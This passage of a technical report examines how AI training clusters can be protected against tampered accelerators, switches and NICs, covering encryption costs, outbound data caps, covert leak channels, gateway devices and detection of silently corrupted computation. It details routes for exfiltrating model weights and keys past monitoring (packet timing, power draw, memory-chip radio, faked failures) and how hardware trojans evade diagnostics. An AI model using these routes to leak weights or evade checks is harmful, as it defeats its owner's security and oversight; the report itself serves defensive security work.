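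A switch can also observe which devices communicate, how much they send and when, which would reveal quite a lot about a training run, though not the weights themselves. In the example cluster, a switch could count the 1 gigabyte that each accelerator sends during the all-gather and use the addresses to work out that each replica has 1,000 members. Multiplying the two gives the model's size, 1 terabyte. The pauses between transfers would show how long each step takes and when the laboratory saves a copy of the weights.

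*NVBleed* (2025) demonstrates an attack on NVIDIA's first two generations of NVLink that requires no access to the network hardware. By measuring activity on the link, an attacker could tell which application was running on another GPU and, in one test, which 3D character it was drawing. This also worked between two virtual machines sharing the same hardware. Encrypting the traffic would probably not prevent the attack, because it relies on how busy the link is. An owner could hide the pattern by sending dummy data whenever the link would otherwise be idle, but this uses power and may compete with real traffic. A hostile accelerator might also vary the timing of its packets to send a message to a hostile switch, which encryption does not prevent.

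A hostile NIC can do all of this, and it is also connected directly to the server. Encrypting network traffic does not stop the NIC from trying to read the server's memory, so the owner still needs the IOMMU described earlier. In confidential computing mode, NVIDIA's GPUs also block outside requests to read the protected part of their memory.

### What encryption cost on Hopper

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, the H100 and H200. This mode encrypts data on the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU. The data passes through a bounce buffer, a shared area of memory that holds only the encrypted copy. Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested already trained language models in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) and found that the mode added little overhead inside the GPU and that most of the slowdown came from moving data over PCIe.

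Hopper does not protect traffic between GPUs in the same way. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVLink traffic between H100s is unencrypted, so GPUs must exchange data through the host to keep it secure. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which treats eight GPUs and four NVLink switches as one trusted unit. NVIDIA says the mode leaves out NVLink encryption to improve performance. It therefore does not protect against hostile switches, which can read all the traffic.

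Lee, Wang and colleagues estimated how much encrypting this traffic in software would slow training. They wrote AES-GCM programs for the GPU and tested them on two, four and eight GPUs training image classifiers and small language models. On four GPUs, each training iteration took 8.68 times as long on average. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, slowed the most, by a factor of 41.6.

The slowdown came mainly from the number of separate transfers. To add up gradients around a ring of *n* GPUs, each GPU sends and receives chunks for *n* − 1 rounds, then for another *n* − 1 rounds to share the finished sums. In every round it must encrypt and tag what it sends, then check and decrypt what it receives. By the researchers' count, that makes 4(*n* − 1) operations per GPU for each sum. GPT-2 XL's gradients were split into 142 sums, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 1,704 operations per iteration.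 When the researchers combined the gradients into fewer, larger transfers, GPT-2 XL ran only 3.03 times slower than without encryption.

The slowdown on a frontier cluster would probably be smaller than these figures. When training GPT-2 XL, each GPU had memory for only one example at a time, so it did little computing between exchanges. The encryption also ran as ordinary GPU software. On a single H100, running times for language models with the researchers' software differed from those with real confidential computing by only 1.3% on average, but this comparison mainly tested traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Still, the experiment is a good reason to build the encryption into the links.

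### What it costs on Blackwell and Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, has encryption circuits in its NVLink connections. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performance NVLink encryption?*, they run at or near the speed of the link. Software support came later. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed Blackwell's confidential mode only for single GPUs. By July 2026, NVIDIA said its B200 and B300 systems could encrypt traffic between up to eight GPUs.

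*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by researchers at Confidential.ai, appears to contain the most detailed public measurements of how encryption affects performance. The researchers ran the same jobs with encryption on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. The measurements don't come from NVIDIA, but Confidential.ai's name suggests it has an interest in showing that confidential computing is practical.

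| Test | Encryption off | Encryption on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing data across four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| Every GPU sending to every other, four GPUs | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% slower |
| Small write from one GPU to another | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About four times as long |
| Training step, 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% longer |
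| Training step, same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% longer |
| Training step, 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% longer |

The differences in the first two rows come from the measured speeds and do not match the paper's figure of about 10% for both. Simple copying between GPUs lost 11% to 18% of its bandwidth, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying.

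The researchers found that the extra training time came entirely from encrypted communication, while arithmetic inside the GPU was unaffected. The mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, slowed less than the ordinary model. If the same 11% to 13% slowdown held across the example cluster, the owner would lose the equivalent of roughly 10,000 to 11,500 of its 100,000 accelerators. The slowdown could be quite different at that scale, because the tests included no traffic between servers.

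Latency increased more than theory would suggest. A sender can prepare the AES outputs before the data arrives, so Petrie and Aarne expect encryption on dedicated hardware to add almost no delay. A receiver that waits for a whole 4,096-byte packet before checking its tag adds about 40 nanoseconds at 100 gigabytes per second. But the small writes in the Blackwell tests took nearly 11 microseconds longer, so most of the extra delay must come from something else. The paper does not give a breakdown.

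Encryption did not make the GPUs draw more power, and they sometimes drew less because they spent more time waiting for data. But a training run that takes 13% longer also keeps the rest of the cluster, including its memory, switches and cooling, drawing power for 13% longer.

NVIDIA's own figures are more favourable, but they are for inference rather than training. The company claims that confidential inference can run at up to 98% of normal speed, and the Blackwell tests broadly support this, with well-configured systems typically losing 1% to 3%. *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), by the confidential computing provider Phala, reports a similar result for the GPU alone, with matrix multiplication on a B300 running at 99.8% of its usual speed. Training slows down more because its GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data over the encrypted links.

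In January 2026, NVIDIA announced Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every internal connection, including NVLink. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale but gives no measurements, and no independent test appears to be public. A larger encrypted domain would be useful because less traffic would have to leave it. Each replica in the example cluster would fill 14 Vera Rubin racks instead of 125 eight-GPU servers.

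### The gap between servers

The most sensitive traffic, the updated weights in the all-gather, must still leave the rack, beyond the reach of encrypted NVLink. On the B200 system, turning on confidential computing blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a NIC copy data directly to and from a GPU's memory. Data going to another server must instead pass from the GPU to its host CPU, across the network to the other host, and then to the receiving GPU.

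This detour can protect data from a hostile NIC if the CPU encrypts the data before handing it over, but the owner must trust the CPU, and the detour is slow. The Blackwell researchers measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between the CPU and the GPU, because only one CPU core encrypted data for each GPU. At that speed, the roughly 2 gigabytes that each accelerator in the example sends per step would take 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds through an 800-gigabit-per-second NIC. Activations that cross between racks during the forward and backward passes would add to the delay.

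The industry's planned solution, a standard called TDISP, does not help an owner who distrusts the NIC, because it makes the NIC one of the trusted parts. TDISP would let a confidential system include both the GPU and the NIC in its trusted boundary, with encrypted PCIe traffic between them, so the direct path would work again at full speed. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, wrote in June that this still depended on wider support, including in the Linux kernel.

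Such an owner needs an accelerator that encrypts its scale-out traffic for the receiving accelerator before any other chip handles it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, ask for something close to this. In their draft, data arrives encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts it, then encrypts it again before it reaches anything the host can access. They point out that Blackwell still relies on the CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code.

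The estimated amount of computation would not rule out such a design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM needs about 75 simple operations per byte, so encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3% of its computing power. The same calculation for an 800-gigabit network connection gives about 0.4%. Given the software tests on GPUs, these figures seem optimistic, at least without special circuits. Petrie and Aarne stress that performance depends heavily on the implementation, and add that running the encryption as GPU software would require a safe way to deliver the keys. They suggest checking the authenticity of a random sample of the traffic if the hardware could not keep up. That would catch a switch that altered many packets but would probably miss one that altered very few, and it would not keep the unencrypted data secret.

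### Losing in-network reduction

A switch cannot perform in-network reduction on AES-GCM ciphertext, because the sum of two encrypted numbers is not an encryption of their sum, and the authentication tags would no longer match. Petrie and Aarne conclude that switches doing this work would have to join the encrypted cluster as full members with their own keys. Each switch would decrypt the gradients, add them and encrypt the total, so the owner would have to trust it again.

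The Blackwell researchers report that confidential computing with encrypted NVLink blocks multicast, in which an NVLink switch copies one message to several GPUs. Software that relies on multicast has to send the data another way.

The price of giving up in-network reduction depends on how the cluster averages its gradients. If *n* accelerators each hold *D* bytes of gradients and pass them around a ring, each one sends

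$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,D$$

bytes in total, which gives the 2 gigabytes or so in the example. If the switches did the adding, each accelerator would send its gigabyte once and receive the total. The owner therefore gives up, at best, a halving of this traffic. In the example, the extra gigabyte would take about 10 milliseconds at 800 gigabits per second, or 0.5% of a training step that lasted two seconds. A cluster that already uses the reduce-scatter and all-gather described earlier loses nothing, because its switches never did any adding.

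The loss could be larger inside a rack, where accelerators that share a layer may have to add up activations many times per step. NVIDIA claims that reduction inside its NVLink switches makes bandwidth four times as efficient with 8-bit numbers. Halving the traffic accounts for only a factor of two, so some of the benefit presumably comes from the smaller numbers.

A switch can add numbers it cannot read. Each accelerator could add a secret random number to its gradient before sending it, and receivers that know the sum of the random numbers could subtract it from the total. The gradients would have to use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, because ordinary rounding would make the subtraction inaccurate. This method keeps the gradients secret, but the switch could still add an error to the total without causing a tag check to fail.

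### Two encryptors in series

All the protections so far fail if the chip that does the encrypting leaks its keys or generates predictable ones. For government networks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has long addressed this risk with its "Rule of Two", which calls for two independent layers of encryption. Thiergart and colleagues' draft applies the rule to links between the sites of a secure AI network. It requires traffic to pass through two encryptors from different suppliers, each meeting at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment.

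The inner encryptor encrypts the plaintext with its own key. The outer encryptor encrypts the result with a different key and sends it over the long-distance link. Matching devices at the other site remove the layers in reverse order. An attacker must defeat both layers to read the data. A hostile outer encryptor can steal only the inner one's ciphertext, and if the attacker knows the inner key, the outer layer still protects the data from anyone tapping the link.

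A hostile inner encryptor could still leak secrets, because it handles plaintext and the outer encryptor roughly preserves packet sizes and timing. It could send the secrets slowly by varying the gaps between packets, and an accomplice on the link could read them without breaking the outer encryption. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would close most of this channel. The outer encryptor would be the natural place to do this, if it is honest.

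The benefit of a second encryptor also depends on the two devices failing independently, as in the earlier formula for duplicated work. Suppose each encryptor has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a shared cause, the combined risk rises to about 0.51%, so the second encryptor only roughly halves the risk. Two brands might share a foundry, a licensed AES circuit, a cryptographic software library or the system that supplies their keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest using an FPGA to make a foundry attack harder, although they propose it for their guarantee processor. An FPGA's owner can choose where each function goes on the chip, so an attacker at the foundry would not know which circuits would later hold the keys.

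The same idea could work inside a cluster, with the accelerator supplying the inner layer of encryption and a NIC from another supplier adding PSP or IPsec as the outer layer. If a trojan made the accelerator's keys predictable, a hostile switch still could not read the traffic unless the NIC was compromised too. The second layer would add another 40 bytes or so to each packet, about 1% of its size. But the accelerators must be able to encrypt scale-out traffic at full speed, and on current NVIDIA systems the detour through the CPU prevents this.

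Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several approved encryptors in series could protect the long links between sites from a nation-state. For now, their draft confines each enclave that holds model weights to a single facility. Staff must carry weights to another site on encrypted physical media if the transfer would exceed the enclave's limit on outgoing data.

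## Can the cluster boundary stop a tampered accelerator from leaking the model weights?

A hostile accelerator holds the unencrypted weights and the encryption keys, so encrypting its links does not stop it from leaking the weights. But an attacker cannot use the copied weights until they leave the building, and the owner can control the ways out. These include outside network links, power cables, the walls, and broken parts that staff remove.

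*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report that draws on input from 21 security experts, lists three routes out for stolen weights: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels. Covert channels carry information in something not intended for communication, such as a machine's power draw. The institute also argues that weights are unusually defensible because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, as they could with an algorithm.

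### A cap on outbound data

Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level in a scale the RAND Corporation published in 2024, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the AI developer's whole secure network is air-gapped, meaning nothing connects it to outside networks. Smaller isolated networks inside it, called Weight Enclaves, contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training and inference. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave.

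The code rules do little against a trojan in the silicon, which doesn't need any software of its own. The draft's main protection against leaks is a physical cap on outbound bandwidth: hardware at the enclave's edge limits how many bytes can leave each second. If the model takes up *S* bytes and the cap is *C* bytes per second, the theft takes

$$T = \frac{S}{f\,C}$$

seconds, where *f* is the fraction of the cap that the attacker can use without anybody noticing. In the worst case *f* is 1. The example model of 1 terabyte would then take about 11.6 days to leave at 1 megabyte per second, and about 3.2 years at 10 kilobytes per second. If monitoring kept the attacker to a tenth of the cap, those times would rise to about 116 days and 32 years. Thiergart and colleagues want such monitoring, but they rely on the cap to limit the damage if it fails.

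A thief might accept a less precise copy of the weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the example model to 250 gigabytes, which would take less than 3 days to leak at the higher cap and about nine and a half months at the lower one. The owner should therefore set the cap based on the smallest copy worth stealing.

The cap is particularly useful against a compromised foundry because it applies to all the accelerators combined. Even 100,000 tampered accelerators working together can leak no more than the cap allows. The hardware that enforces the cap has to be trustworthy, but there is far less of it to check.

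The approach assumes that the weights are much larger than anything the enclave legitimately needs to send out. That is probably false for a cluster serving the public, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an owner would need other controls if the assumption failed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs answering customers could produce 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) per second. With the extra data that a streaming service sends with each token, the output would be about 40 gigabytes per second, enough to carry the example model out in 25 seconds.

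Even for a laboratory's internal use, a cap could be restrictive. If a token is about 4 bytes, a cap of 10 kilobytes per second allows 2,500 tokens per second, roughly what one or two of those GPUs would produce. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-hungry systems inside the enclave and reducing the output before it leaves, for example by removing the model's working notes from its answers. A model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out. Their main use case is a laboratory where AI does much of the research, so most of the model's work would stay inside anyway. Training alone would fit under a cap more easily, since progress reports are small and the finished model can stay in the enclave. The draft leaves the cap values open.

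### When a stolen key is enough

A 32-byte encryption key would leak in about 3 milliseconds under a cap of 10 kilobytes per second. Even at 1 byte per second, it would leak in about half a minute, so no workable cap can stop keys from leaking.

A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the data it encrypts. If a hostile accelerator leaks its session keys while hostile switches inside the enclave record the ciphertext, the attacker gains almost nothing, because the recordings are as large as the weights and still have to get past the cap. Leaked keys are dangerous when the attacker can obtain ciphertext outside the enclave, for example from a fibre between two buildings or a backup disk in somebody else's storage.

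Suppose the owner split the example cluster between two sites, with 50 replicas at each, and averaged the gradients around rings that crossed the link between them. At each of the 1,000 positions, the accelerator just before the crossing would send 99 of the 100 updated slices over the link in every all-gather. Someone tapping the fibre during a single training step could record 99% of the model in encrypted form. Tampered accelerators could leak the 1,000 session keys needed to read it, 32 kilobytes in total, through the lower cap in about three seconds. The encryptors in series described earlier would help, because they add keys that the accelerators never hold.

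Changing keys often is the usual way to limit the damage from a stolen one. Tinfoil points out that when a service answers users' requests, rotation means that one compromised key exposes only some of them. Rotation helps less in training, because every step sends the whole model again. It does not help against the trojan described earlier that makes session keys predictable.

This risk may explain why the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when it is encrypted. The usual standard for US facilities that handle classified information requires this only for unencrypted traffic.

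### Hiding data in permitted traffic

An accelerator seldom has its own route out of the cluster, so an attacker would have to hide the stolen data in traffic that the owner's software sends anyway, perhaps with the help of a hostile network card. For example, a computer opening a connection picks a temporary port number, and choosing between two numbers can convey one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, that would leak about 10 megabytes a day. The gaps between packets, their order and the total volume of traffic can also carry information.

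Cankaya and colleagues' recording device, which they call a Secure Gateway Device, addresses these channels. They designed it for international agreements on AI, under which an inspector would want to confirm that a data centre's operator was not running secret computations. The device would sit on every link between the cluster and the outside world. An outgoing packet would go through these steps:

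1. Before the packet arrives, the operator's and the inspector's equipment each generate a random number, commit to it and then reveal it. Combining the two gives a shared random number that neither side could choose.
2. An "active warden", a component that rewrites traffic, replaces the port and any other freely chosen header fields with values made from these random numbers, and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a record of about 200 bytes for each connection so that replies still reach the right machine.
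3. The warden holds the packet in a buffer and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in its timing.
4. A separate processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the packet's contents or of a group of packets, and sends only the hash to the inspector.
5. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The operator can recompute the hashes to check that the inspector's processor is sending nothing else, and the inspector can check that the operator's equipment has not altered them.

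Because of these checks, the two sides never need to trust the same processor. The splitters can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, which either side could examine under a microscope.

The device blocks information hidden in headers and most of what is hidden in timing, but it only records the contents. A trojan could therefore still leak weights by hiding them in the wording of the model's answers. The inspector could later choose hashes at random, have the operator produce the original data and repeat the computation in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 of them would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. That might deter an operator who fears exposure, but by then a thief might already have the weights. The repeat computation would also need hardware without the same trojan.

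Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with replay checks, about 0.1 bits of leaked data could remain hidden in each token of a model's answers, because it could pass for variation caused by accelerators' tiny rounding differences. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way. Under the SL5 draft's approach, an output of 2,500 tokens per second would leak only 250 bits per second, and the terabyte would take about 1,000 years. The researchers suggest making the model's answers exactly reproducible, so that rounding differences could no longer explain any variation.

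An attacker could also send out data by cutting off answers at chosen tokens and making the cutoffs look like hardware faults. At normal failure rates this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day, which is too little to matter for the weights but would reveal a 32-byte key in about six hours. To counter this, the warden could add fake failures that an outsider couldn't tell from real ones.

Nobody appears to have built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second in their example. They expect suitable hardware to keep up, and note that other researchers have built active wardens that handle 100 gigabits per second. They estimate that twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits per second while using about 13% of a mid-range FPGA that costs $4,000 or less. The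 complete system still needs testing, especially by people trying to defeat it.

### Radio, power and other physical channels

A gateway is useful only if all data leaving the cluster has to pass through it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the ways around one. Some require hidden equipment, such as ultrasonic transmitters, which researchers have used to send 17 megabits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel. An attacker who controlled only the accelerators would have a harder time, but ordinary chips can also give off usable signals. Researchers have sent 100 kilobits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall using the radio emissions of standard memory chips. In another experiment, malicious software sent 1 kilobit per second along a power line by varying how much electricity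 a processor used. A trojan in all 100,000 accelerators could perhaps vary the whole cluster's power draw in step, which might be detectable outside the building.

An estimate of the fastest possible leak comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

$$C = B\,\log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

Here *C* is the channel's capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the available frequency range, and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The defender can weaken the signal with shielding and filters and raise the noise with a jammer. Limiting a channel with a 1-gigahertz range to 1 kilobit per second requires the signal's power to be about 1.4 million times lower than the noise's.

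MIRI's example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with metal sheets between the racks and radio jammers inside. Sensors can check for hidden signals during brief pauses in the jamming, or by subtracting the jamming noise, which the defender knows. The cooling water falls through open air inside a tank, which interrupts any sound or electrical signal in the pipes. At the enclosure's edge, the defender's equipment converts light signals to electrical ones and back, which removes anything hidden in unusual wavelengths.

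Power cables are harder to protect because filters block high frequencies but must let the ordinary supply through. MIRI calculates that the low frequencies typical filters pass could carry up to 4.3 megabits per second across the 64 power cables of one eight-rack group, enough to leak the example model in about three weeks. MIRI proposes adding jamming to the cables, which it expects to reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

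MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. For the example cluster, in racks of 72 accelerators, that comes to roughly $6 million to $26 million, excluding guards and inspections. These figures come from a three-week research project, and nobody has built a prototype. The design aims to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second because eliminating them would cost far more.

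MIRI also assumes an attacker who loses if caught even once, as a government secretly breaking a treaty might. This assumption suits a laboratory less well, because discovering a theft does not bring the weights back. Thiergart and colleagues instead prescribe permanent shielding for the rooms and for the racks that process protected models, along with power conditioning and a ban on wireless devices. Their draft does not settle how strong the rack shielding should be.

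The table shows how long each route would take at the stated rate. The figures for model answers, packet counts and faked failures come from Cankaya and colleagues, and those for radio and power from MIRI.

| Route | Rate | 1 terabyte of weights | A 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound cap of 1 megabyte per second | 8 Mbit/s | 11.6 days | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Outbound cap of 10 kilobytes per second | 80 kbit/s | 3.2 years | 3 milliseconds |
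| Model answers from 200,000 GPUs, with replay checks | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | Under 0.01 milliseconds |
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | 1.9 kbit/s | About 130 years | 0.1 seconds |
| Radio from memory chips, through concrete | 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 3 milliseconds |
| Varying a processor's power draw | 1 kbit/s | About 250 years | 0.3 seconds |
| Faked failures | 1 kbit per day | About 20 million years | About 6 hours |

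### What the boundary must trust

Moving the defence to the boundary reduces the number of chips that must be trusted, but some must still be, because rate limiters, active wardens and hash processors all contain chips. If the foundry that made the accelerators also made these chips, an attacker there could disable the boundary defences and steal the weights in one operation.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that builds on the gateway design, Cankaya trusts no processor, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it had it made and assembled in its own country. The proposed system instead relies on optical parts that contain no logic, on guards and random inspections, and on each party's own small trusted chips. Cankaya notes that nobody has yet built an active warden directly into an FPGA's circuits, and that engineers are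 still testing whether passive splitters work on the fastest links inside AI clusters.

Unlike the parties to a treaty, a laboratory can choose all the boundary equipment itself. A limiter for 10 kilobytes per second can be slow, so an older factory with no connection to the accelerators' foundry could make it. The laboratory could also put limiters from two suppliers in series, so that the weights could leave faster than the cap allows only if both failed. Closely inspecting a few simple chips, or even building the limiter from separate components, is much more realistic than inspecting 100,000 accelerators.

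Training data also has to come in, often in large volumes. A data diode, a link that physically carries data one way, can let it enter without giving the weights a way out. In Cankaya's version, the sending side has a laser but no light detector, the receiving side has a detector but no laser, and splitters let the owner watch for any signal going the wrong way. A diode does not stop an attacker from hiding instructions for a trojan in the training data, and the gateway design doesn't limit this either.

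Weights could also leave the cluster by less obvious routes. The cap has to cover the management network as well as the main one. A disk or network card returned to its supplier for repair could carry weights in its own storage, so the owner should destroy failed parts instead.

### Training across several sites

A strict cap makes it very difficult to train one model at two sites. Suppose again that the example cluster is split between two sites, with 50 replicas at each. Even if each site adds up its own gradients and sends only the total, it must send 1 terabyte per step in each direction. With two-second steps, the link would need to carry 500 gigabytes per second each way, half a million times the 1-megabyte-per-second cap. Under the cap, a single exchange would take 11.6 days.

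The encrypted physical media that the SL5 draft requires for such transfers could handle the volume, since a terabyte fits on one drive, but a daily courier would allow only one exchange a day instead of 43,200. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily gradient exchanges as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. They accept that training across sites might be infeasible under this rule. MIRI is more optimistic about low-bandwidth training. It thinks an operator secretly training a model could manage with far less bandwidth than normal for a moderate loss of efficiency, though it gives no figures.

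A courier's drive also brings back the problem of stolen keys. If the drive carries the updated weights, anyone who copies it and gets the key from a hostile accelerator has the whole model, so the owner would have to guard the drive as closely as the enclave.

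## Can repeated or checked computation catch a chip that returns wrong results?

The cluster's owner has to check the arithmetic to catch wrong results. A cap on outbound data doesn't stop them, because they go into the model rather than out of the cluster. Encrypted links don't either, because an accelerator encrypts wrong numbers the same way as right ones. Training teams already do some checking, because ordinary defects also cause silent data corruption, but most of their methods assume that faulty chips are rare and fail independently.

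### Accidental errors in large clusters

Early reports concerned CPUs. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) described a case in a Facebook application and a library of tests that the company had run on hundreds of thousands of machines. Meta (2022) reported that tests on machines taken out of service might take six months to find faults, while tests run alongside normal work could find 70% of the same faults within 15 days. Only the out-of-service tests could find the other 30%.

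Such faults became routine when training runs grew to thousands of accelerators. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3. Meta (2025) later put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that previously worried engineers. At that rate, the example cluster would contain about 100 faulty accelerators even if nobody had tampered with any.

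ByteDance has published the most detailed recent figures. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector called AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of training. At that rate, the example cluster would have slightly more than one incident a day. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, but 40% appeared only after about a year of use, so passing every test on arrival is weak evidence that a chip will keep working correctly.

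Training loss is an unreliable way to detect faulty chips. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy servers and on 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. Results from the healthy servers matched bit for bit. On the faulty servers, the error in the gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's size, and the loss during the main training phase looked similar to that on the healthy servers, but the weights drifted away from the correct ones. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the faulty servers, the loss sometimes spiked, and in some cases the errors ruined the weights entirely.

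Most large laboratories now look for faulty hardware by replaying the work. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google says that finding a faulty machine on earlier runs could take many hours. Its software now immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each device. After an anomaly, Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same training data. Healthy halves should produce identical hashes of the data that passes between groups of layers. Comparing the hashes identifies the suspect group. Training then resumes without it, and engineers replay the step on that group and a healthy one to find the first wrong result. SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time the researchers submitted their paper. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026)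 uses a simpler remedy on models of up to 1.3 billion weights, recomputing the latest step when an update to the weights looks harmful.

### Why tests for defects miss a trojan

Even accidental faults often escape testing. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's diagnostics caught only two of eight machines with known faults. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Many faults appear only in certain programs or with certain input values, and some defective GPUs gave a wrong result as rarely as once in 100 million repeats of the work that had exposed them. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier training runs because the activations in those runs were smaller.

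The rare-value and counter triggers described earlier create such conditions on purpose. An attacker with a copy of the vendor's diagnostic programs could also choose a trigger that none of them produces. A trigger that needs heavy network traffic would not fire on the idle machines that Google scans. A clean test after an incident is also weak evidence that a chip is sound. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it passed every diagnostic, but the fault returned a month later. A trojan on a timer could likewise pass every test after a restart and then fire again later.

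Researchers often test their detectors by injecting artificial errors, which can differ from real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that fewer than half of the bit-flip errors were single-bit flips, based on more than three million simulator-hours of experiments on a GPU design. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) models permanent faults from manufacturing defects and ageing. Neither kind of experiment covers an adversary who picks errors that the detector tolerates.

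Another weakness of replay is that it starts only after something looks wrong. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's tensors by 1% or 10% during training, and the loss initially differed by less than 5%. The difference became harder to see as training continued. An attacker could cause errors of this size without triggering a replay.

The comparison also needs a healthy reference. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one replica is sound, and acknowledge that voting fails if every replica returns the same wrong answer. They would then use known-good machines and the vendor's diagnostics. That is sensible for rare, independent defects, but a foundry compromise could leave no known-good machines, just as it could leave no golden chip.

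### Running the work twice or three times

The most direct check is to repeat all the work on other accelerators. In the example cluster, the owner could group the 100 replicas into 50 pairs and give both members of each pair the same training data. Any difference between a pair's gradients would reveal a fault, but this would halve the cluster's useful output. With three copies, the owner could also identify the wrong one by majority vote, but useful output would fall to about a third.

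Some repetition adds almost no overhead because training software often does it already. To save memory, the software discards activations after the forward pass and recomputes them for the backward pass. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two results, and this check found 12 of its 18 incidents. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called SpareTrain that uses the same recomputation, along with idle GPU time, to reduce the overhead of duplicating all computation.

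Xia and colleagues repeat only the part of the computation in which errors do the most lasting harm. They corrupted 100,000 values at 1% of the training steps in two small language models, testing each part of the model separately. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that decide how strongly each word in a text influences the others, had little immediate effect on the loss but caused the largest differences by the end of training. They therefore compute the queries and keys twice and check the rest of the forward pass for values of unusual size. This increased the running time by 1.65% to 6.76% in their tests.

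These savings depend on repeating the work on the same chip. Xia and colleagues assume that a temporary fault will not affect both runs in the same way, but a trojan triggered by particular inputs would defeat this check by corrupting both runs identically, just as it defeats a spare processing element. The chip also calculates the fingerprints, so a trojan could falsify them. An owner can avoid this second problem by repeating the work on another accelerator and having the receiving chips hash the data they receive. If a hostile accelerator calculated the hash of its own output, it could report the hash of a correct result and send a different one.

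If every accelerator carries the same trojan, the owner can still try to avoid the trigger by changing the inputs. For example, doubling every number in one matrix before a multiplication and halving the result afterwards gives the same answer, unless a number becomes too large or too small for its format. Rearranging the rows of the first matrix rearranges the rows of the result in the same way. Lei and colleagues used scaling of this kind to find the range of values in which a defective GPU failed. Scaling should also defeat a trigger that activates on one exact number, but not one that responds to a pattern the scaling preserves, such as the ratio between two neighbouring values.

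### Re-running a random sample

Repeating a random sample costs much less than repeating everything. Suppose the owner repeats a fraction *s* of all units of work and a trojan corrupts *k* units. Each corrupted unit escapes the sample with probability 1 − *s*, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-s)^k$$

| Share of work repeated | 1 corrupted unit | 10 units | 100 units | 300 units | 3,000 units |
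|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% | 95% |
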